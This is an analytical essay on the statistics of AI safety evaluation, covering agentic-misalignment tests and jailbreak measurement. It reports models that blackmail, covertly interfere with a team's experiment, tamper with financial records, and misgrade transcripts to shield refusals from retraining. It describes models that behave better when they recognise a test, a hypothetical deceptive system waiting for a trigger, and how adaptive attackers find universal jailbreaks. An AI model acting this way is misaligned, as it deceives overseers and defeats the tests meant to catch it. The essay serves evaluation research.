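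The blackmail researchers had conceded much of this. Nolan quotes their statement that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", while real deployments usually offer other options. They also told VentureBeat that they had not seen such behaviour in real use. They defend staged failures as an early warning. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) argues that a concrete example lets developers measure a problem and build safeguards before agents get more authority. It cites a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to try to change his mind.

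The critics seem right about frequency, but a developer who has trained a model never to blackmail anyone still learns something from the study, because blackmail in a contrived story is a failure of that training.

### What later models do

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test. This rate is also a conditional probability, and its meaning depends on how the developer achieved it.

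In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 percent. But training on test-like cases lowered the failure rate under the test distribution without reducing misbehaviour in a separate, broader assessment, which made the tests less useful for detecting problems.

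A smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test just as much and also improved results on the broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report that only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were trained on any of the test-like cases. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone, but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They say that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the current tests does not guarantee that it is safe.

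Other scenarios still produce failures. Lynch and colleagues ran new ones 20 times per model in 2026. In the first, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. In the second, a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself from investors. In the third, an agent finds that its company has misreported a safety result. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each model misbehaved:

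| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with financial records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

Gemini hid its interference in 11 of its 19 cases, while the other four models always told the team what they had done. The first two columns rank the models very differently. One likely reason is that misbehaving means defying users in the first scenario and obeying one in the second. If an evaluator took a weighted average of the two columns, Grok would look worse than Gemini whenever the fraud scenario had more than about 55 percent of the weight.

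The measured rates are also imprecise. Gemini's 11 covert cases are consistent with a long-run rate from 34 to 74 percent, and a model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail up to 14 percent of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they adjusted each scenario while testing it on particular models. They developed the first scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and might have found equally bad behaviour in other models if they had searched as hard.

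### When the test changes the behaviour

Language models can respond to signs that they are in a test, whereas a die rolls the same way in a laboratory as in a casino. In a version of the blackmail study, the researchers asked models to decide whether the situation was real. VentureBeat reports that Claude blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was a test.

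These percentages don't prove that Claude's conclusion caused the difference. The researchers did not assign the conclusions at random, and whatever led Claude to treat a run as real may also have made blackmail more likely. Lynch and colleagues report a later experiment that comes closer to testing the cause, in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 percent. Interfering with a model's internals can have side effects, but this result suggests that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

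When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, the first model in the series of perfect scores, it declined to report full results for its blackmail scenario and two similar ones. The model had often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025).

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' first scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for the researchers. If so, a test could overstate how often a model misbehaves in use.

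Other features of the context can matter as much. Lynch and colleagues had models grade 18 transcripts in which an assistant had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The graders had to decide only whether the assistant had complied. When told that a grade of "non-compliant" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "compliant" 85.6 percent of the time. When the grades had the opposite consequence, it did so 16.7 percent of the time. If evaluators use a model as a judge, context can therefore change both the behaviour being tested and the grade it receives.

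### How easily models can spot a test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognises different tests. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading it. The simulated conversations in the table are real conversations in which GPT-5.2 rewrote the last reply.

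| Share of transcripts | Traditional evaluations | Real use | Simulated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classed it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
| Model stated that it was in an alignment test | 0–26.8% | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| Model reasoned about oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% | 0.076% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

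The first row shows that transcripts contain enough information to separate traditional tests from real use. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 notices the difference while working, since the detector saw the whole transcript and was told to look for it. Summerfield and colleagues made this objection to an earlier study of the same kind, pointing out that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The first row also doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 behaves differently in tests, or in which direction.

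If a model did behave differently, the effect could be large. Imagine an agent that blackmails at Claude's two rates, 6.5 percent when it takes the situation for a test and 55.1 percent when it takes it for real. Suppose it takes 99 percent of staged cases and 5 percent of real ones for tests. Its blackmail rates are then

in testing: 0.99 × 6.5% + 0.01 × 55.1% ≈ 7%

in use: 0.05 × 6.5% + 0.95 × 55.1% ≈ 53%

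This combines figures from different models, so it is only an illustration. But the detector's results limit what a good test score can guarantee. The failure rate in use is at most L times the tested rate, where L is the largest ratio of any context's frequency in use to its frequency in testing. The detector classed 94.6 percent of real conversations as real, but only 1.1 percent of the transcripts from the least recognisable evaluation, so L is at least 85 for that evaluation. Where the detector classed every transcript in an evaluation as a test, the evaluation's results give no useful bound on failures in the 94.6 percent of real conversations it classed as real.

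Simulated conversations largely avoid this problem, since the detector flagged them at almost the same rate as real ones. But they contain too few emergencies to replace staged tests.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions that it is in a test may not make the remaining runs trustworthy, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that differed between prompts announcing a real user and prompts announcing an evaluator. They then checked whether the pattern also separated real conversations from questions in a published honesty test. At its best, it correctly ranked a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, more than 70 percent of the time in every model, compared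 with 50 percent for guessing.

Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign that the model recognised it. The internal pattern was also nearly useless for predicting which answers would show recognition, and for most of the models it did no better than a random pattern. Models may register tests without mentioning them, or the pattern may partly reflect the style of the prompts. Strengthening the pattern made some models mention tests more often, which supports the first explanation. Under either explanation, an evaluator can't conclude that a model failed to recognise a test just because it didn't mention one.

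### An input that the testers cannot produce

A model's behaviour can change for innocent reasons when there are signs of a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely adapted too closely to test-like material from one that pursues different aims when it detects a test. The two can behave identically throughout an evaluation, so evaluators can't tell from the results which one they have.

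The Alignment Research Center considers the worst version of the second kind. Imagine a system that wants to cause a catastrophe and behaves well until it has a good opportunity. It expects to receive a particular input, x*, that will provide one. The testers don't know about x*, or know about it but have no way to produce it. On every other input the system is harmless. Every test distribution T that they can build has T(x*) = 0, and q(x) = 0 everywhere else, so

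p_T = Σ T(x) q(x) = 0

The system's failure rate is zero under all of these distributions, so more tests drawn from them would not reveal a failure. In use, the failure rate is at least the probability that x* occurs times the probability that the system then acts on it.

One of the centre's proposals is to widen the distribution. Testers could add enough random noise to the training inputs to give every possible input some probability. But most of the dangerous inputs in this distribution might be nothing like those that occur in practice, and each would be extremely rare. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every text of 200 tokens is equally likely, any particular text has a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Testers could also use other AI systems to write more realistic dangerous inputs. The centre would then estimate the chance that this process produces a catastrophe, without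 waiting for one to occur.

Some probabilities are too small to measure by sampling and have to be estimated from the model's internals. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. A more general method is to describe the distribution of activity in the network's first layer, approximate the resulting distribution in the next layer, and repeat this through to the output.

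Internal estimates might expose a deceptive system that occasionally mistakes a test for a real opportunity. If it made this mistake once in a billion runs, testers would need about three billion runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An internal estimate could help without being very accurate, because a harmless system should cause catastrophes far less often than once in a billion runs.

The centre acknowledges that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments, and it considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed. For example, a network might calculate a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, calculate it again in the next, and check whether the two agree. The answers always agree, but a method that doesn't track where the first one came from would treat them as separate coin tosses and put the chance of agreement at 50 percent. Exact estimates are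 also infeasible in general, because they would require solving problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. All of these estimates also need a reliable detector of catastrophic actions, which the centre does not yet know how to build.

Neither wider distributions nor internal estimates would catch every system like the one triggered by x*. The centre's remaining hope is to understand future inputs as well as the system does. If the system has learned to expect x*, it did so in training, and a good enough method might extract that information and include it in the estimate.

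The result would be a credence rather than a frequency. In one of the centre's examples, a function has N possible inputs and is equally likely to fail on none of them or on exactly one, and nobody can work out which. If all inputs are equally likely, its failure rate is either 0 or 1/N. The centre thinks the reasonable estimate is 1/(2N), which can't be the true rate but allows for a failure that nobody has found.

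## Jailbreak tests and inputs chosen by an adversary

With jailbreaks, the problem is that people outside the company are working hard to find inputs its testers missed, whereas the Alignment Research Center worried about an input that testers have no way to produce. Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make it break its rules that a judge counts as successful. They use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new kind of attack is better than an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often don't support such claims.

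On their account, a measured rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, and a threat model has to define that probability. The threat model specifies what counts as success, how likely an attacker is to have each harmful goal, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. Let G be the distribution over goals, C the criterion for misbehaviour as before, and y₁ to y_K the model's replies to K attempts at a goal g. One common version of the probability is

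α = P[ C(g, y_k) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to K ], with g ~ G

Despite its name, this kind of rate measures how many goals were achieved, not how many attempts succeeded. A goal counts once whether one attempt at it succeeded or all of them did.

### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the difficulty. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40 percent on the standard one. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about future patients, so the trial has to be a good guide to them. The doctor is also assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, leaving aside side effects and cost. But comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would be unfair, however many patients took part.

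They call the corresponding requirement for attack success rates conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A second requirement, measurement validity, is that each rate be a good estimate of its own probability.

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89 percent of goals against a Llama 2 model, while an established rival managed 31 percent. The rival got one final reply per goal. Huang and colleagues' own method collected 392 replies per goal, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. By the at-least-one formula, an attack that works once in 100 tries works at least once in 392 tries with probability

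1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try could have beaten the reported 89 percent, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

An attack's success rate over many tries depends on how its chance of success varies across goals, as well as on the average chance per try. Suppose an attack always works on 20 goals out of 100 and never works on the rest. Its success rate is 20 percent whether it gets one try per goal or 49. If it instead has a 20 percent chance on each try at every goal, the rate is 20 percent with one try and almost 100 percent with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme case when they tested Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The one-try rate stayed near 20 percent under most of them, while the rate for 49 tries varied widely.

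An attack that gets many tries should be compared with a baseline that gets just as many. In a large comparison, Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaking methods about 50 tries per goal but gave undisguised requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each undisguised request, they got a success rate of 83 percent on a small Llama 2 model. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent on that model, and most had scored below 60. Different judges scored the two sets of results, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from the extra tries.

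*Fair ASR* (2026) reports that many evaluations still let each attack keep its original search settings, so the attacks have unequal budgets. Unequal budgets can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks, A and B, on Vicuna, a small open model. A succeeded on 64 percent of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, and B succeeded on 32 percent with one reply. When both were limited to five replies, A succeeded on 16 percent and B on 66 percent. The change also left A with fewer starting points for its search, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

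A test can also count a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. If ten independent attempts each have a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 percent, which matters to someone who needs one dangerous answer. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.1 percent, which matters more to someone who wants to sell a dependable jailbreak.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied why jailbreaks with high published success rates often do worse when someone tries to reuse them. They give the example of a method with a published rate of 80 percent that yields a prompt that works five times out of ten. In their experiments, requiring ten successful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and one method fell from 96 to 80 percent. The whole decline disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so in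 this experiment it came from inconsistent judging rather than unreliable attacks.

### What the judge and the test set contribute

Judges can disagree even when none of them is random. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attack methods on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. The first judge looks only for stock phrases of refusal, the second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model that follows a written rubric. These are the results for four of the methods:

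| Attack method | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| B | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| C | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| D | 62% | 7% | 53% |

The first and last columns rank the four methods in exactly opposite orders. Replies that only restate the request explain Method C's 96 percent. Such replies contain no refusal but help nobody, and they made up 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers reviewed. The classifier scores C far higher than the rubric does and B far lower, so neither is consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues did not check any of the judges against independent human labels, so the table shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

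This also happens outside laboratory comparisons. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used program that scans models for vulnerabilities. They kept the attacks and the models' replies fixed and replaced only the judge. The two judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

A judge's errors also become more damaging as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies, independently each time. If an attacker gets 100 replies and all of them are harmless, the judge will report at least one success 87 percent of the time.

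Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look safer. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the expected rate is

t α + f (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two models that attackers actually break half the time, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. On the first model, the judge counts 76 percent of successful attacks and 16 percent of failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46 percent. On the second, it counts 90 percent of successful attacks and 30 percent of failed ones, so the reported rate is 60 percent. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. In a similar real case, researchers noticed that two of their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one, but rarely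 made that mistake with other models.

The requests in a jailbreak test also need checking, because some may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues' 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported jailbreak success rates above 80 percent for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in that category, one would clearly break the policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless, so answering those two should not count as misbehavior.

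Small test sets and minor technical choices add further error. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that 75 successes on 150 requests are consistent with a true rate from 42 to 58 percent. When they ran one attack on one model with several reasonable versions of the software, the success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. A ten-point difference between two papers therefore means little unless the researchers used the same code, judge and budget.

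### An attacker who learns

Even if researchers fixed all of this, they would still have a rate for only one set of attacks, and real attackers change their attacks according to what works.

Suppose one of 1,000 prompts works half the time and the others never work. A person who picks prompts at random succeeds about five times in 10,000 tries. A person who picks at random until a prompt works, and then keeps using it, succeeds about 4,000 times in 10,000 tries. The model and the list of prompts are the same, but the second person puts all the probability on the working prompt once they find it.

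In general, if q(x) is the chance that input x produces the misbehaviour, then for any measure D

Σ D(x) q(x) ≤ max q(x)

because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. An attacker who learns pushes the left side towards the right. The inputs that receive the weight depend on the model, on what other attackers have published, and on what the developer has blocked since, so no measure fixed in advance describes them.

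*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers, who work with the AI safeguard testing organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning combinations that succeed on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tested 1,000 mostly random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose from the same building blocks.

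| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Combinations chosen by the expert succeeded 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. Grok's share of successful combinations remained higher than Gemini's, but the ratio fell from 3.5 in the random set to 1.7 in the expert's. The expert's attacks also worked best in much the same places as the random ones, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert didn't adapt the attacks to either model's replies, and the project left out methods that do, so a determined attacker could presumably do better still.

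If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the share that work. Up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still work, and an attacker needs only one. The earlier bound of L times the tested failure rate doesn't help either, because L is 100 million if the attacker always uses one combination and the test drew all of them with equal probability.

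Chouldechova and colleagues' framework partly solves this problem by specifying the attacker instead of the inputs. A threat model can define the attacker's tools, time and rule for choosing the next attempt. The probability is then over whole attacks, including the choice of goal, the attacker's random choices and the model's replies, so the inputs can differ between models without making the comparison unfair. The reference class problem that arose with rides still applies to attackers, because someone has to decide which attacker to specify, and an amateur with one afternoon will give a very different result from a government agency.

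### Does a break exist, and what does it cost?

Computer security has traditionally avoided these choices. Its central question is whether an attacker can break the system at all and, if so, what resources the attacker would need to find a way to do it.

This approach has several advantages for language models. It doesn't require a guess about attackers' habits, which they can change as soon as they learn what the guess was. A low average failure rate also offers little protection if anyone can find the failures and share them. When the request is for help with a biological weapon, even one success may be too many. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model can try another, so the weakest widely available model may matter more than the average one.

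Governments sometimes act in response to a single jailbreak. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyberattack requests.

But a working jailbreak nearly always exists. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK's AI Security Institute, where he works, had broken every frontier system it tested. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but AI Frontiers reports a jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. This is unsurprising because there are so many possible inputs. If each of 100 million combinations had an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that none worked would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The combinations aren't independent, because a good defence blocks many at once,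 but they are also a tiny fraction of what a person could type.

Asking only whether a jailbreak exists can't rank models if the answer is yes for all of them. The government shut off Fable 5 over one alleged jailbreak. In July 2026, Fable 5 resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, while more than 400 worked on Grok 4.5. (Anthropic may have strengthened Fable 5's safeguards between the shutoff and the test.) A regulator who asked only whether a jailbreak exists would treat the two models alike. The question can't guide spending either, because the answer would still be yes after a developer made jailbreaks 40 times as hard to find.

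As with the blackmail study, a single successful jailbreak refutes a claim that a model will never do something. For most other decisions, it is more informative to ask, as security researchers do, how much effort and money an attacker would need to succeed.

### Effort to the first success

The effort an attack takes can be expressed as a probability. Let T be the effort an attacker needs for the first success on a randomly chosen goal. One can then plot P(T ≤ b), the chance of success within a budget b, for every budget from one attempt upwards. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing this curve because a rate at a single budget can mislead. In an invented example, one model has a 1 percent chance of failing on each attempt at any goal, while another fails on half of the attempts at a fifth of the goals and never on the rest.

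| Attempts per goal | Model that is slightly weak everywhere | Model that is very weak on a fifth of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |

Which model is safer depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. The first is safer against an attacker who gives up after ten, and the second is safer against one who makes 100.

Researchers have proposed several ways to summarize the curve in one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less weight to successes that took more steps. *TRACE* divides the average budget used per goal by the success rate, which gives the average budget used per success. This average can be much higher than the number of attempts any success took. If half the goals are achieved on the first attempt and the other half fail on all 100 attempts allowed, the average is 50.5 attempts per goal and 101 per success, even though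 every success took one attempt. The other 100 attempts per success were made on goals that were never achieved.

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in experts' time. Davies reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the difference as 40-fold. A success rate of 100 percent for both models would not have shown this improvement. The institute also found that models' general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, and developers need this kind of information when deciding what to spend.

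The improvement was uneven. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies says this unevenness is how a model can look robust in the developer's own report and then produce toxic replies that users post online soon after release. Reports that give a jailbreak time should therefore list the attacker goals it covers.

Developers have started to report results at more than one budget. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least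 one. In a separate test of 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer's screen, 0.54 percent of attempts succeeded. Those successes all came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5 percent of the time. A developer would learn this from the scenario counts but not from the overall rate.

Another test used 1,130 attacks selected because they worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.2 percent chance of breaking Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance in 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1 percent and 20 percent.

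Anthropic warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks, since a model can do well on them and still be vulnerable to new ones. It calls the threat model in its tests with adaptive attackers deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact target and risks detection with every attempt. But the coding test may be too easy in one respect, because its automated attacker had learned from earlier models and was not retrained on Opus 5. Opus 5 could therefore look stronger than it would against an attacker retrained on it.

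FAR.AI expresses effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that no search succeeded below an estimated $14,000. That figure is based on the number of failed attempts, much like a 3/n bound, and does not show what a cleverer search would cost. Timm and colleagues treat the dollar figures as a relative guide for attackers who lack their tools. The gap is still useful because $58 would deter almost nobody, while $14,000 might deter an amateur, though not a well-funded group.

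All of these figures measure the effort the first person needs to find a jailbreak. If that person posts it online, other attackers can copy it in a few minutes and use it until the developer notices and blocks it. So even if finding a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, the developer also has to watch for jailbreaks in circulation and respond quickly. Testing the model alone doesn't measure how well the company does that.

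## Very large deployments and failures too rare to see in testing

Even when nobody is trying to break a model, its users may send enough messages to run into failures that its testers missed. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day, and one that occurs once in a billion would happen two or three times. It would take billions of ordinary tests to rule out failures that rare.

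In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, q(x), which is the chance that it gets a harmful answer, even if it never gets one during the test. This distinguishes a query that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries from one that does so once in a billion, though the model will almost always refuse both.

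### Three measures of risk

Suppose users will send n queries, x₁ to x_n. Jones and colleagues define three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries:

max q(x_i)

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold τ, such as one half:

P[ q(x) > τ ], with x ~ D

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once:

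1 − (1 − q(x₁)) × (1 − q(x₂)) × … × (1 − q(x_n))

Averaged over random queries, this equals the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. None of the three accounts for how much harm a failure does.

Two systems can have the same failure rate but differ greatly on the other measures. Suppose system A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every query. System B fails every time on one in a million queries and never fails on the rest.

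| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Aggregate risk over a million random queries | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk over a million random queries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% chance of being 1, otherwise 0 |
| Share of queries that fail more than half the time | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of a failure in ten repeats of the worst possible query | 1 in 100,000 | 100% |

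A test that sends random queries and samples one answer to each can't distinguish these systems, however large the test is, because each new query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure in both. An evaluator who sees a failure should therefore send the same query again. System A will almost certainly answer it properly the second time, while system B will fail again.

A user of system B who repeats the bad query will get a failure every time, and so will anyone they share it with. But once B's developer finds the query, they can fix the problem by blocking it, though in practice they would also have to block paraphrases, which can have very different elicitation probabilities. Blocking a query in system A would achieve almost nothing, so its developer would have to retrain the model or check its answers before users see them.

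Most real systems are between A and B, with elicitation probabilities that vary from query to query. As with jailbreaks, the average probability is then not enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) take the chance of at least one failure when someone sends a single query k times, 1 − (1 − q(x))^k, and average it over queries. This average is never higher than the chance of at least one failure from k different random queries, and it can be much lower.

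*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how an attack's chance of success varies between harmful requests. In one simulated setting, an attack succeeds 9 percent of the time on average. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, picking a new harmful request at random each time, has less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing every time. That chance rises to about 26 percent if the attacker picks one request at random and uses it for all 100 attempts.

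### Extending a straight line

When elicitation probabilities are small, the aggregate risk is close to their sum, so a few large ones can outweigh all the others. With the file agent, a kind of context that appears once in 10,000 accounted for ten out of every eleven failures, yet a random test of 1,000 contexts would have about a 90 percent chance of including none of that kind. But Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk where no single query had a high elicitation probability, as with system A.

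Jones and colleagues forecast the largest values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. Just as the average of many random numbers tends to follow a bell curve, their maximum, suitably rescaled, tends to follow one of three other kinds of distribution under fairly general conditions. The researchers assume that the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, applies here.

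They first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

Higher probabilities have higher scores. If the scores have a Gumbel-like tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

ln P[ score > ψ ] ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set the left side to ln(1/n) and solve for ψ:

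ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the forecast score ψ. Converting the score back to a probability gives q = e^(−e^(−ψ)), which is between 0 and 1 for any score.

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, they treat the highest score as the level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, the second highest as the level two in 1,000 reach, and so on down to the tenth, which about one in 100 reach. They then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from the test and the other three are forecasts.

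| Number of queries | Score that one query in that number exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 | −1.9 | 1 in 800 |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 44% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failures. The forecast is that a deployment of a million queries would include a query on which the system fails nearly half the time.

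Jones and colleagues argue for a Gumbel tail by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They reason that taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

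### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer to each question. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular sentence containing that answer, using the model's token probabilities instead of sampling replies. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Anthropic released both Claude models in 2024, so the results are not direct evidence about current models.

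The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest risk from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases and too low in 34 percent. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln q. That forecast was too low in 72 percent of cases, probably because most of the data came from ordinary queries, which provide little information about the worst ones.

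The straight-line forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the same forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

The straight line had a larger advantage for behaviour frequency, with an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 or more for the log-normal fit. For aggregate risk over up to 500,000 queries, forecast from 1,000, the average error was 1.3 for the straight line and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

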